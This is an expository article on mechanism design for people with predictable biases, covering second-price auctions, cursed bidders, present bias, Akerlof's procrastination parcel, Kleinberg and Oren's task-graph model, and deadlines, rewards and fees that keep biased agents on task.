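# Designing mechanisms for players who make predictable mistakes: present bias, cursed bidders and the remedies proposed

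## What changes when participants make predictable mistakes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for people who each pursue their own interest, such as the rules of an auction, a contract or a gym's booking system. The designer decides what participants may do, such as what they may bid, and how their actions determine who gets what and who pays. Together, these rules are called a mechanism. Most of economics predicts behaviour under existing institutions, whereas mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and works back to an institution that would produce it. Computer scientists have added other concerns, such as how much communication and computing the rules require, and call their version algorithmic mechanism design.

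Classical theory usually assumes that participants reason correctly. A smaller body of work replaces that assumption with a formula for the mistake they make, so that a designer can calculate what they will do and write the rules accordingly.

### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose a painting is worth 90 dollars to Ann, 70 to Ben and 40 to Cara. Each knows their own value, and nothing the others know would change it. Economists call these private values. The three submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ann wins, pays 70 dollars and gains 20, while Ben and Cara neither pay nor gain anything.

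Ann cannot improve on this. A bid of 75 would leave her price unchanged, since Ben's bid sets it, and a bid below 70 would lose her the painting and the gain of 20. Ben could beat her with a bid of 95, but he would then pay 90 for something worth 70 to him. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) sets out the general proof for students. Let B be the highest bid among the other participants. Whatever the bid, a bidder with value v either loses and gains zero, or wins at price B and gains v − B. Bidding exactly v wins whenever v − B is positive and loses whenever it is negative, so it always gives the better result. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that is best for a participant whatever the others do.

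In an ordinary first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins. Everyone therefore has to bid below their value, by an amount that depends on their rivals. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which proposed the second-price rule, works out a simple case in which N bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each should bid (N − 1)/N of her value, or two-thirds of it when there are three bidders. To work out that fraction, a bidder must know how many rivals she has and how their values are distributed, and must trust them to make the same calculation. Vickrey worried that some bidders would be too unsophisticated to find the right strategy, and he counted it among the main advantages of the second-price rule that each bidder need only appraise the item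 for herself, "at a considerable saving in mental strain". His rule is in that sense an early remedy for limited reasoning, though it still relies on each bidder judging her own value correctly.

### What a designer asks of a mechanism

A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice. It is individually rational if taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying away, and ex-post individually rational if this holds whatever information the others have, not just on average. Ex-post budget balance means that the seller never pays out more than it collects. The second-price auction has all of these properties, but not every mechanism does. Vickrey's article also describes a public agency that gets buyers and sellers to report supply and demand honestly by paying suppliers more in total than it collects from purchasers. Vickrey doubted that anyone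 could justify the expense.

Welfare is the total true value that the allocation creates. Payments don't affect it, because the seller gains whatever Ann pays, so welfare in the example is 90. Revenue, what the seller collects, is 70. A seller who cares about revenue might set a reserve price of 80, refusing all lower bids, and so get 80 from Ann. But if Ann's value had been 75, that reserve price would have left the painting unsold and lost 75 of welfare.

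The ideal mechanism is often impractical, so computer scientists ask how close a practical one comes. They choose a benchmark, usually the ideal mechanism's performance, and try to prove that their mechanism achieves at least a certain fraction of it in every setting the theorem covers. That fraction is the worst-case approximation ratio. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) defend even a 50 percent guarantee, because a mechanism with that guarantee may well reach 90 percent on typical inputs and the benchmark was seldom achievable anyway. For example, the natural extension of Vickrey's auction to 20 different items would require each bidder to report about a million numbers. When the quantity measured is a cost, the benchmark is the lowest possible cost, so the ratio is at least 1. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) model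 a project as a path through a graph of costly steps. They divide the cost a biased person incurs by the lowest possible cost and use the result as a "price of irrationality".

### Perceived and true utility

Now suppose Ben mistakenly believes the painting is worth 100 to him, when it is still worth 70. He bids 100, wins, and pays Ann's bid of 90. He thinks he has gained 10, but he has lost 20. Welfare falls from 90 to 70 because the painting goes to Ben instead of Ann, who values it more, while the seller's revenue rises from 70 to 90. Ben's incentives still worked as intended, since 100 was his best bid given what he believed.

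True utility is what a participant actually receives, while perceived utility is what a biased participant believes he will receive when he makes his choice. The usual proof that truthful bidders cannot lose money is that the winner never pays more than her bid, and her bid equals her value, so she never pays more than her value. The second step fails for Ben because his bid equals his perceived value. The welfare guarantee also fails, because giving the item to the highest bidder now maximises the value people think they are getting. Incentive compatibility has to refer to perceived utility because people act on it, but individual rationality and welfare are of little use unless they refer to true utility.

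Ben's error was arbitrary, but *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes a common source of similar errors. A cursed bidder correctly predicts how often others will make each bid, but puts a weight χ, between 0 and 1, on the false belief that those bids are unrelated to what the others know. The mistake is harmless with private values. But when rivals have information about the item's worth, their low bids suggest that it is worth less, and a cursed winner gives this too little weight and can overpay.

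*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) looks for auctions in which a cursed bidder maximizes her perceived utility by reporting honestly, yet never pays more than the item is truly worth to her. These requirements conflict, because protecting a bidder who overestimates the item may require the seller to pay bidders, which puts budget balance at risk. Misperception can also expand the set of outcomes a designer can achieve. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) shows that cursed players can reach outcomes that are incompatible with the incentives of players who read one another correctly.

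 The payoffs that cursed players expect are simply not the payoffs the mechanism delivers.

### Present bias

The other mistake that recurs in this literature concerns time. The standard way of writing it down comes from Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), who borrowed the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how one generation cares about the next. If uₜ is the satisfaction a person gets in period t, then in period t she ranks her options by

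Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ measures ordinary patience, with each extra day of delay reducing a payoff's weight by the same proportion. The factor β, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight of all future payoffs by the same proportion relative to now. Today, the day after tomorrow counts δ times as much as tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, the day after it counts only βδ times as much. The relative weight the person gives the two dates has changed, although she has learned nothing new.

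*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with a worker who must choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Suppose β = 1/2 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. On February 1 both dates are in the future, so the seven hours count as 3.5 and the eight as 4, and she chooses April 1. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 4, so she puts the work off. Any β below 7/8 produces this reversal. Someone with β = 1 never reverses her choice, however impatient she is, because the passage of time changes the weight of both options by the same proportion.

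True utility is less clear here than it was for Ben, who lost money. The February self and the April self disagree, and it takes an argument to say which is mistaken. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge this difficulty and adopt the long-run view, that of an imaginary earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. The alternative is to call one plan better only when the selves in every period agree, but this often leaves two plans unranked even when all the selves but one prefer the same plan. Claims that a mechanism makes present-biased people better off usually depend on adopting the long-run view, which is reasonable for procrastination but is not the only possible standard.

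### Knowing one's own bias

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on how biased she expects to be later. A naive agent expects to have no bias later, while a sophisticated agent predicts her later bias correctly. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare them using an example in which a person can see a film on each of four Saturdays, with the films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. She must miss one film to write a report, whose reward comes later and is the same whichever week she writes it. As before, β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

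An agent must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, and present bias makes her count future losses at half their value. Someone without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A naive agent, who doesn't foresee her own bias, compares losing 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. She waits again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13, so she misses the best film. A sophisticated agent also waits on the first Saturday, but she foresees that she would wait on the third. On the second Saturday she therefore compares losing 5 now with half of 13, and writes the report.

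Foresight helps when the cost comes first but can do harm when the pleasure does. Suppose the same person instead has a coupon for one film. The sophisticated agent knows she would use the coupon on the third film if she waited that long. This makes waiting less attractive on the second Saturday, and therefore on the first as well.

| Agent | Value of the film missed for the report | Value of the film seen with the coupon |
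|---|---:|---:|
| No bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

Most people presumably fall somewhere between sophistication and complete naivety. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) describe them with a second number, β̂, the bias a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a completely naive agent has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive agent has a β̂ strictly between the two. Partial awareness does not always help. In the report story, a person with β = 1/2 who expects β̂ = 0.6 does as well as the sophisticated agent, but one who expects 0.7 believes she will write on the third Saturday and misses the best film, just as a completely naive person would. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that any degree of naivety, however slight, leads to severe procrastination in some circumstances.

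Some evidence supports the middle position. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Goldner, 2023) recounts an experiment at MIT in which students set their own deadlines for three assignments. A student without bias has no reason to choose a deadline before the last day of classes, yet only 27 percent chose that day for all three. Students with deadlines did better than students without them, and those required to meet evenly spaced deadlines did better still. This suggests that the students knew about their bias but underestimated it.

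### Mistakes a designer can work with

People also make random mistakes. Goldner (2023), in *Behavioral Economics I*, presents a standard model of this, quantal response, alongside cursedness. In this model, people choose randomly but are more likely to pick better options. A designer can make these mistakes less harmful, but has no particular direction in which to push people's choices. Present bias, by contrast, leads people to delay unpleasant work, and a deadline or a fine can push them to do it sooner.

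The data do not always show clearly whether people err in the direction the models predict. Eyster and Rabin examined data from laboratory juries, in which a juror should consider what the others' votes imply if her own vote is decisive, and a cursed juror neglects to do so. The large juries directly supported the model, but the small ones did not. Once Eyster and Rabin allowed for how much each error cost, however, the errors that cursedness predicts were more frequent than other errors.

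Three questions apply to every mechanism built on a model of predictable mistakes: what does the participant get wrong, what must the designer know about the mistake, and whose utility does the design serve?

Which remedy works depends on the mistake. A deadline may help someone who misjudges how she will behave later, but it does not help a bidder who misjudges what her rivals know.

A second-price auctioneer doesn't need to know anything about the bidders, but a designer who wants to correct a bias needs to know how strong it is. In the report example, a fine of just over 1, payable later, for missing the first Saturday would get a naive agent with β = 1/2 to write at once. With β = 1/4 the fine would have to exceed 7, and the designer seldom knows which β the agent has. Most of the literature treats the bias as fixed, but *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception* (2024) lets people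 give up some utility to avoid misperceiving, so the rules influence how large the mistake is.

The question of whose utility to count is most important when somebody profits from the mistake, as the seller did from Ben's. A seller might still want to protect bidders from their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues observe that companies that lose money may stay away from later auctions, and that a mobile operator that overbids for radio spectrum may go bankrupt and leave the public without the service.

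## Akerlof's parcel: procrastination as a path through a graph

A worker who puts off an unpleasant job on April 1 makes one mistake, but procrastination more often consists of many small delays, each easy to excuse. The best-known account of how these delays add up is Akerlof's story about a box of clothes.

In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof describes his own procrastination. His friend Joseph Stiglitz, another economist, visited him during a year he spent in India. Luggage limits kept Stiglitz from taking a box home, so he left it for Akerlof to send. Akerlof estimated that sending it would take a full day's work. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), he recalls that every morning for more than eight months he "woke up and decided that the next morning would be the day". A few months before he left India, he gave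 up and put the box in with a shipment that another friend was taking back to the United States.

### Why the same excuse works every day

Akerlof turned the story into a small model. Sending the box costs c, the value of a day's work. Each day without the clothes costs Stiglitz x dollars, and Akerlof cared about that loss as much as Stiglitz did. At the end of the year, the box can be sent for free. The only distortion in the model is Akerlof's present bias.

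Kleinberg and Oren simplify this by dropping the free shipment and requiring the parcel to go within n days. Let b be the factor by which a cost grows in a person's mind when it falls today, so that b = 1/β. On day t, sending the parcel at once feels like a cost of bc + tx. Sending it tomorrow feels like c + (t + 1)x. Tomorrow looks better whenever

(b − 1)c > x

This condition does not depend on the date. If waiting looks better on the first morning, it therefore looks better on every later morning, and the sender does not mail the parcel until the last permitted day.

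The bias need not be large. Suppose the day's work is worth 100 dollars and the clothes are worth 1 dollar a day. The condition then holds for any b above 1.01, so a person who inflates today's costs by 2 percent will delay every time. If we restore Akerlof's free shipment, at the end of a 365-day year, this person loses 365 dollars' worth of use to avoid a cost of 100 dollars. He keeps planning to send the box tomorrow until about day 265. After that, the remaining use is worth less than the day's work, so even someone with no bias would wait for the free shipment. The figures are invented, but they reproduce the pattern of Akerlof's story.

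Each day's delay in this example wastes only one dollar, but Akerlof stressed that such trivial errors can add up to a large loss. He also questioned economists' usual practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. A man who puts off sending a parcel 265 times has not shown that he prefers to keep it, because his choices follow his perceived utility. Akerlof concluded that people like this may be better off with fewer options, and that part of a manager's job may be to set schedules and deadlines.

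The argument works only if he is naive. If he had known on the first morning that he would still have the box at the end of the year, he would have compared a perceived cost of 100b for sending it that day with 365 dollars of lost use. He would then have kept the box only if he inflated immediate costs by a factor of more than 3.65.

### The task graph

One could tell similar stories about tax returns, dental appointments and unfinished theses, each involving different amounts of effort and different dates. Kleinberg and Oren wanted to study all of these situations together and, in particular, to find the one in which present bias does the most harm. It is much easier to search through all possible graphs than through all possible stories.

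A graph here is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). In a task graph, each node is a state of progress, such as "day 3, parcel not sent", and each edge is a step from one state to another, with a cost. The person starts at node s, and the goal is node t. The graph has no cycles, so a person never returns to a state they have left.

Write d(w) for the true cost of the cheapest route from node w to the goal. A present-biased agent standing at node v looks at every node w that she can reach in one step and picks the one that minimises

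c(v, w) + β·d(w)

where c(v, w) is the cost of the step. The next step counts in full and everything after it is scaled down by β. She takes that one step, and then she does the calculation afresh from where she now stands. By then the step she had planned to take later is immediate and has regained its full weight.

In Kleinberg and Oren's first worked example, the agent has β = 1/2 and three routes to the goal. One runs through a and b, with steps costing 16, 2 and 2. The other two start with a step to c, costing 8. From c she can go through d, with two more steps costing 8 each, or through e, with steps costing 2 and then 16.

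| Route | True cost | Perceived cost at s | Perceived cost at c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s, a, b, t | 20 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | not available |
| s, c, d, t | 24 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| s, c, e, t | 26 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

At s, the route through d appears to have the lowest cost, 16, so the agent moves to c at a cost of 8. She recalculates at c, where the step to d has an immediate cost of 8, while the step to e costs only 2 and the 16 that follows is still in the future. She goes to e, where she has no further choices and incurs the 16. Her total cost is 26, the highest of the three routes, and the lowest is 20. Kleinberg and Oren call the ratio of these two totals the cost ratio, which here is 1.3.

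No agent follows the route through d, whatever its β. An agent with β above 2/3 takes the cheapest route from the start. An agent with β below 2/3 sets out for c intending to go on to d, but then goes to e instead, because from c, e looks better than d for every β below 3/4.

The parcel fits the same scheme. There is a node for each day, an edge of cost x from each day to the next, and an edge of cost c from each day straight to the goal. The agent delays if x + βc < c. This condition is slightly stricter than the one derived above, because today's loss of the clothes now counts in full, like today's other costs, but the behaviour is the same. With the days in a row and the goal to one side, the graph looks like a fan.

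### How bad it can get

If the cost of sending the parcel is constant, the loss from procrastination grows in proportion to the delay. Sending it after n days costs c + nx instead of c. Kleinberg and Oren found that a small change to the problem makes this loss grow exponentially.

Suppose an agent moves through nodes v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, and each step along this row has zero cost. She can also finish directly from any node vⱼ at cost μʲ, where μ is greater than 1 and less than 1/β. At each node before vₙ, she compares finishing now, at cost μʲ, with finishing one step later, which she perceives as having cost βμʲ⁺¹. Because βμ is less than 1, finishing later seems less costly, so she waits. She keeps waiting until she reaches vₙ, where she has to finish at cost μⁿ, although she could have finished at v₀ at cost 1.

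With β = 1/2, μ = 1.5 and n = 10, she can finish at the start at a cost of 1, or plan to finish at the next node at a cost of 1.5, which feels like 0.75, so she waits. At the next node finishing costs 1.5, but the 2.25 due one node later feels like 1.13, so she waits again. At v₉ finishing costs 38.44, but the 57.67 due at v₁₀ feels like 28.83, and she waits once more. The cost ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, and ten more nodes would raise it to about 3,325. Steps between nodes are free in this example, but a small cost for each one, with μ slightly lower, leads to the same behaviour.

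The cost ratio cannot get much worse than this. In a later version of their article, Kleinberg and Oren show that one step can multiply the lowest remaining cost by at most 1/β. The lowest-cost route from v has a true cost of d(v), and the agent perceives its cost as no higher than that. If she steps to another node u instead, the route through u must seem to cost no more, so c(v, u) + β·d(u) is at most d(v), which means d(u) is at most d(v)/β. The cost ratio in a graph with n nodes, counting the start and the goal, therefore never exceeds (1/β)ⁿ⁻². The example has 12 nodes, so the limit for β = 1/2 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a μ of 1.99 gives 974.

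These are worst cases, and they depend heavily on β. Someone with β = 0.9 will tolerate a rise of at most 11 percent per step, which keeps the ratio below 2.9 over ten steps. Over fifty steps the ratio can reach about 190, so mild bias is dangerous mainly in tasks that offer many chances to delay.

### Large losses require a fan

Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever the cost ratio is exponential in the size of the graph, the graph contains a large version of the one in Akerlof's story, so no very different graph is as harmful.

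"Inside it" needs a definition, because a real task graph rarely looks exactly like a fan. Sending the parcel might take five errands instead of one step, and a day might pass through several states. Graph theorists handle this with minors. A minor of a graph is any graph that can be made from it by ignoring the direction of the arrows, merging connected groups of nodes into single nodes, and deleting whatever is not needed. A k-fan is a row of k nodes, each joined to its neighbours in the row, plus one hub joined to all of them. The theorem is that for every growth rate λ above 1 there is a fraction ε above 0 such that any sufficiently large graph of n nodes with a cost ratio above λⁿ has a k-fan as a minor, with k at least εn.

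The proof ranks nodes by the cost of their cheapest route to the goal, with costs rescaled so that the cheapest route from the start costs 1. A node has rank 0 if its cost is at most 1, rank 1 if it is more than 1 but at most 1/β, rank 2 if it is more than 1/β but at most (1/β)², and so on. Since one step multiplies the remaining cost by at most 1/β, the agent's rank can rise by at most 1 per step, though it can fall by any amount.

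If the agent's path costs more than λⁿ, then at least one of its fewer than n steps costs more than λⁿ/n, which is still exponentially large. At the node where she took that step, every alternative must have looked at least as bad, so even the lowest-cost route from there had exponentially large cost. The node's rank, k, is therefore at least some fixed fraction of n. The agent started at rank 0 and climbed to k without skipping a rank, so her path to that node contains nodes of every rank in between.

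For each rank, we choose the last node on this stretch of the path that has it. The cheapest route from that node to the goal never touches the stretch again. It can't meet a later node, because all later nodes have a higher rank and a cheapest route never passes through a node farther from the goal than its start. It can't meet an earlier node, because the agent went from that node to the chosen one, and a way back would create a cycle. All these cheapest routes meet at the goal. To get a fan, we merge them, without their starting points, into the hub, then cut the agent's path into segments with one chosen node in each and merge each segment into a single node.

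In the example with β = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, the ranks of v₀ to v₁₀ are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. There are seven different ranks, so this construction yields a fan with seven nodes in its row. The graph also contains a larger fan, with eleven nodes in its row, but the proof is not designed to find the largest one.

Kleinberg and Oren left open how large the ratio can be when a graph has no fan of a given size. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) answers this question. If a graph has no k-fan as a minor, for k of 2 or more, its cost ratio is at most (1/β)ᵏ⁻², and a fan with k − 1 nodes in its row reaches this bound. With β = 1/2, for example, a task graph without a 5-fan can cost the agent at most eight times the minimum, even if it has thousands of nodes. The earlier theorem covers only very large ratios in large graphs, whereas this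 one gives a designer a bound for any graph.

Based on these results, Kleinberg and Oren advise anyone who organises complicated work to avoid long series of points at which a person can either finish or put off finishing. The advice is sound, though the theorem shows only that a large ratio requires a large fan. A large fan may be harmless. If another day without the clothes had been bad enough to outweigh the bias, Akerlof would have sent the box on the first morning, and the graph would have been the same fan with different numbers on its edges.

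The structure of the work can also rule out exponential losses. In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021) consider a reader who wants to learn a set of concepts from books of different lengths, and who always starts with the shortest book in whatever plan looks best. She underestimates the effort of the remaining books and may well read too many, but her cost ratio is at most the number of books she reads. Her remaining task never grows, because the books in the best original plan would still be enough at every stage. She therefore never adopts a plan that seems to take more effort than that one, and no single book she picks can take more effort than that whole plan. By contrast, the agent in the example with μ = 1.5 takes ten steps that require no effort and one that requires a great deal, and her total effort is almost 58 times the minimum because her remaining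 task grew while she waited.

The direction of the error also matters. Fomin and colleagues also prove that someone who overestimates future costs (β above 1) incurs at most β times the minimum cost in tasks like the reader's. A person who expects later work to be twice as hard as it will be therefore incurs at most twice the minimum cost.

### How many ways there are to go wrong

So far β has been fixed, but a designer usually faces many people with different biases, and β can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1. The number of routes through a graph can also be enormous. A project with 20 stages, each of which can be done in two ways that take two steps each, has 80 edges and more than a million routes. A designer might worry that people with slightly different biases would take all of them.

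Kleinberg and Oren prove that, across all values of β, agents take at most as many different paths as the graph has edges, which here means at most 80. At a node with several outgoing edges, the perceived cost of each option is the cost of the step plus β times the remaining distance, which is a straight line when plotted against β. The agent picks the option whose line is lowest. Each line is lowest over one unbroken interval of β or not at all, so once β rises past the end of an edge's interval, agents at that node never choose that edge again.

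As β rises from 0, the agent's path at first stays the same and then changes at some value of β. At the first node where the new path departs from the old one, the edge that the old path used drops out and will not appear in any path for a higher β. Every change of path therefore eliminates at least one edge, and the final path still has edges in use, so there cannot be more paths than edges. Kleinberg and Oren construct graphs that come close to this limit, in which the number of paths grows with the square of the number of nodes, as the number of edges does.

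In principle, then, a designer can list every route present bias could lead people to take through a task, along with the range of β that leads to each. In the small example with three routes, the list has two entries, divided at β = 2/3. The designer doesn't need to know each person's β exactly, but still has to know how many people fall on either side of 2/3.

The count also assumes that agents break ties in a consistent way. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, retell the parcel story with a conference reviewer called Bob. His reviews take 6 hours and are due on Friday, each day's distraction takes 3 hours, and β = 1/2. On Monday, writing the reviews feels like 6 hours, and so does wasting 3 hours and writing them on Tuesday, because β halves Tuesday's work. Bob spends 6 hours in all if he breaks such ties in favour of work, and 18 if he breaks them in favour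 of distraction. If he tosses a coin each day, he spends just under 9 on average. In larger graphs, ties alone can give a single agent with a fixed β exponentially many possible paths with different costs, so Dementiev and colleagues propose treating the cost ratio as a random quantity.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but Bob's case points to a more general weakness, which is that a small change in the inputs can greatly change the model's prediction. The model predicts that he writes the reviews on Monday if the distraction takes 3.1 hours, but that he waits until Friday and spends 17.6 hours in all if it takes 2.9. Nobody measures the length of a distraction that precisely, and few people are so regular that twelve minutes would decide whether they do the work on Monday or Friday.

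### What the model leaves out

The agent in a task graph knows every cost in advance and meets no surprises. Akerlof's own story doesn't quite fit this condition, because a friend turned up with a shipment. Someone who thinks such an opportunity is likely has a good reason to wait, and an observer who counts only the days of delay could mistake her patience for bias. But Akerlof reports that he decided every morning to send the parcel the next day, which suggests bias, since someone waiting for an opportunity would not keep making that plan.

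The model also leaves out other people, so costs do not depend on what anyone else does, and nobody sends reminders or shares the work. Kleinberg and Oren also set aside ordinary impatience by taking δ = 1, and they measure the agent's loss by adding up true costs regardless of when they fall. This is again the long-run view of welfare, which is natural for a parcel or a term paper. It is more doubtful if the steps are years, because even a person without present bias may have reason to prefer a somewhat larger cost later, and a plain sum would then overstate what she loses by waiting.

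Apart from her present bias, β, the agent is an implausibly good planner. She finds the shortest path to the goal from every node, however large the graph, and errs only in the weight she gives to the next step. She also never learns from her broken plans, and believes each new one as firmly as the first. The theorems depend on both assumptions, and researchers still use them. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) keeps the same choice rule, breaks ties by a fixed order, and adds a second party who wants the agent to finish.

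That second party has to worry because the agent in this version can also give up. In the basic model she must reach the goal, however much work it takes. Most people would drop a job that had grown from 1 to almost 58.

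## A student with two projects: deadlines, rewards and penalties

To let the agent give up, Kleinberg and Oren place a reward r at the goal of the task graph. At each node, she quits if the perceived cost of her best remaining plan exceeds the perceived reward, βr. She discounts the reward even when one step remains, because she collects it only after doing the work. The reward affects whether she continues but not which route she prefers.

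Suppose a job has two steps, requiring 1 and then 4 units of effort, with a reward worth 7 units and β = 1/2. At the start, the work seems to require 1 + 2 = 3 units and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the student begins. Once she has done the first step, the second requires the full 4 units while the reward still seems worth 3.5, so she quits, which economists call abandonment. She has wasted 1 unit of effort, although finishing would have left her 2 units ahead.

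### The three-week course

In Kleinberg and Oren's fuller example, a student on a three-week course must complete two small projects by the end, in whichever weeks she likes. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she only attends class, 4 if she also does one project, and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16 to her and β = 1/2, so she always perceives the reward as 8. The plans that take the least effort put the projects in different weeks and require 9 units in total, for a true gain of 7.

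The table gives the perceived cost of each choice when she still has both projects to do.

| Start of | No project this week | One project | Both projects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Week 1 | 1 + 8/2 = 5 | 4 + 5/2 = 6.5 | 9 + 2/2 = 10 |
| Week 2 | 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 | 4 + 4/2 = 6 | 9 + 1/2 = 9.5 |
| Week 3 | too late to pass | too late to pass | 9 |

She does nothing in week 1, intending to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In week 2 she decides to do both in week 3. In week 3, doing both costs 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course.

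The instructor could raise the reward to at least 18, so that half of it covers the cost of 9 she faces in the last week, but she would still do the work in the way with the highest total cost, 11. A better remedy is to make the first project due at the end of week 2. This deletes one node from the graph, the state in which two weeks have passed and she has done no projects. Her best option in week 2 is now to do one project, at a perceived cost of 6, and the other costs 4 in week 3. Both are below 8, so she finishes at a total cost of 9. With this deadline, a reward of 12 would also have been enough.

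In week 1 the student would see no point in this deadline, since she already plans to do a project in week 2. In week 2 she would want to remove it, because it raises her perceived cost from 5.5 to 6. An instructor who wants her consent should therefore ask for it in week 1.

The deadline also works without precise knowledge of her bias. Without the deadline, a student drops out if her β is below 9/16, but with it she finishes as long as her β is at least 1/3. If her β is between 1/8 and 1/3, she starts the course but quits in week 2, when even one project no longer seems worth the effort. If her β is below 1/8, she gives up at the start.

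No deadline can help a student without bias, because she never reverses her choices. If the deadline deletes her original plan, she has to take a route that requires at least as much effort, or give up; otherwise she follows the plan. A biased student can gain because she will later make choices she would not make for herself now, and deleting options can rule those choices out.

### Options that must stay although nobody takes them

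More generally, suppose the designer cannot change the reward but can delete nodes and edges. Kleinberg and Oren call what remains a motivating subgraph if the agent reaches the goal in it. In the course example, the instructor could even prescribe a full timetable, with no project in week 1 and one in each later week, and the student would follow it. But Kleinberg and Oren found that prescribing a single route can fail in other cases, because an agent who reaches the goal in some subgraph may not reach it when only her route through that subgraph remains.

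Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*, describe a student with β = 1/3 who is considering a five-day course worth 59 to him. As in the parcel story, they multiply today's cost, here by 3, instead of shrinking later ones. An even plan costs 6 on the first day and 10 on each of the other four, or 46 in all. A plan with a lighter start costs 6, 6, 10, 16 and 10, or 48 in all.

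| When he decides | Perceived cost of the even plan | Perceived cost of the lighter start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before day 1 | 58 | 60 |
| Before day 2 | 60 | 54 |
| Before day 3 | no longer possible | 56 |
| Before day 4 | no longer possible | 58 |
| Before day 5 | no longer possible | 30 |

With only the lighter plan, he would never enrol, because 60 is more than 59. With only the even plan, he would enrol and quit after a day. With just these two plans, he enrols planning to follow the even one, switches to the lighter one on day 2, and finishes with a true gain of 11. The original course also has a third plan, which postpones still more work. He would switch to it on day 3 and then drop out, because the 21 units of work left for the last day would feel like 63. The only way to get him to finish is to delete the third plan and keep the other two.

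Kleinberg and Oren compare such cases to someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert violinist, finds the practice too demanding, and still gets something out of playing. This can happen without anyone misleading her, but a designer could build the same structure on purpose to lure people into work they would otherwise refuse.

The designer has to keep only a limited number of unused options. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a motivating subgraph from which nothing more can be removed consists of the agent's route and some bypasses that leave the route and rejoin it. They also prove that each node in it has at most one outgoing edge off the route. If a node had two, the agent would never plan to take the costlier one, so the designer could delete it without affecting her behaviour.

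### Why the right deletions are hard to find

A computer can easily check whether a given subgraph works by simulating the agent step by step. The course graph has 12 edges and so only 4,096 subgraphs, which a computer can test in full. A project with 80 edges has more than 10²⁴, too many to test one by one.

Tang and colleagues proved that finding a motivating subgraph is NP-hard. A fast method for this problem, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the graph's size, would yield fast methods for every problem in the large class known as NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

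Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a task graph. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause is a statement such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the graph, the agent can reach the goal only along one main route, which has a node for each clause. She keeps going only if the next clause node has an exit that she plans to take but will not take once she gets there. Each exit has two parts, and each part may take little effort or a lot. If both take a lot, the plan looks too hard and she quits. If both take little, she leaves the main route and later gives up. If one takes little and the other a lot, she stays on the main route. Tang and colleagues chose the effort levels so that a clause node has an exit that keeps her going only if the assignment satisfies the clause. Several clauses share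 the same variables, so the problem is hard because the designer cannot settle separately the exits that the agent plans to take but never does.

Even a nearly optimal subgraph is hard to find. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) cite their earlier result for graphs with n nodes. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a subgraph that works with less than √n/3 times the lowest possible reward. For 900 nodes, that factor is 10, while the best guarantee they had found was 1 + √n, or 31.

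Fomin and Strømme asked whether simple subgraphs are easier to find, measuring simplicity by the number of nodes at which the agent has a choice. If there are none, the subgraph is a single route, and a fast method works backwards from the goal, recording for each node the lowest-cost route on which the agent would never quit. Allowing even one node with a choice makes the problem NP-hard, but the proof relies on costs with enormous numbers of digits, which nobody has for real tasks. If all costs are whole numbers with a modest total, a fast method exists for any fixed number of such nodes, although it slows down quickly as that number grows.

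The designer could also place small rewards along the way. Tang and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient total is NP-hard too, whether or not the designer is allowed to promise rewards that the agent never collects. Kleinberg and Oren had warned that such rewards could be exploitative.

### Fees instead of prohibitions

Albers and Kraft proposed that the designer charge for unwanted steps instead of forbidding them. They assume that the designer does not profit from the fees, which might go to charity. A fee larger than the reward has the same effect as forbidding the step, so fees can achieve everything that prohibitions can.

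In the course example, the instructor could let the student skip both projects in week 2 for a fee. The perceived cost is 5.5 for skipping them and 6 for doing one, so any fee above 0.5 makes her do one if it is due immediately. If the fee is due at the end of the course, it has to exceed 1. In either case she does the project and never pays the fee.

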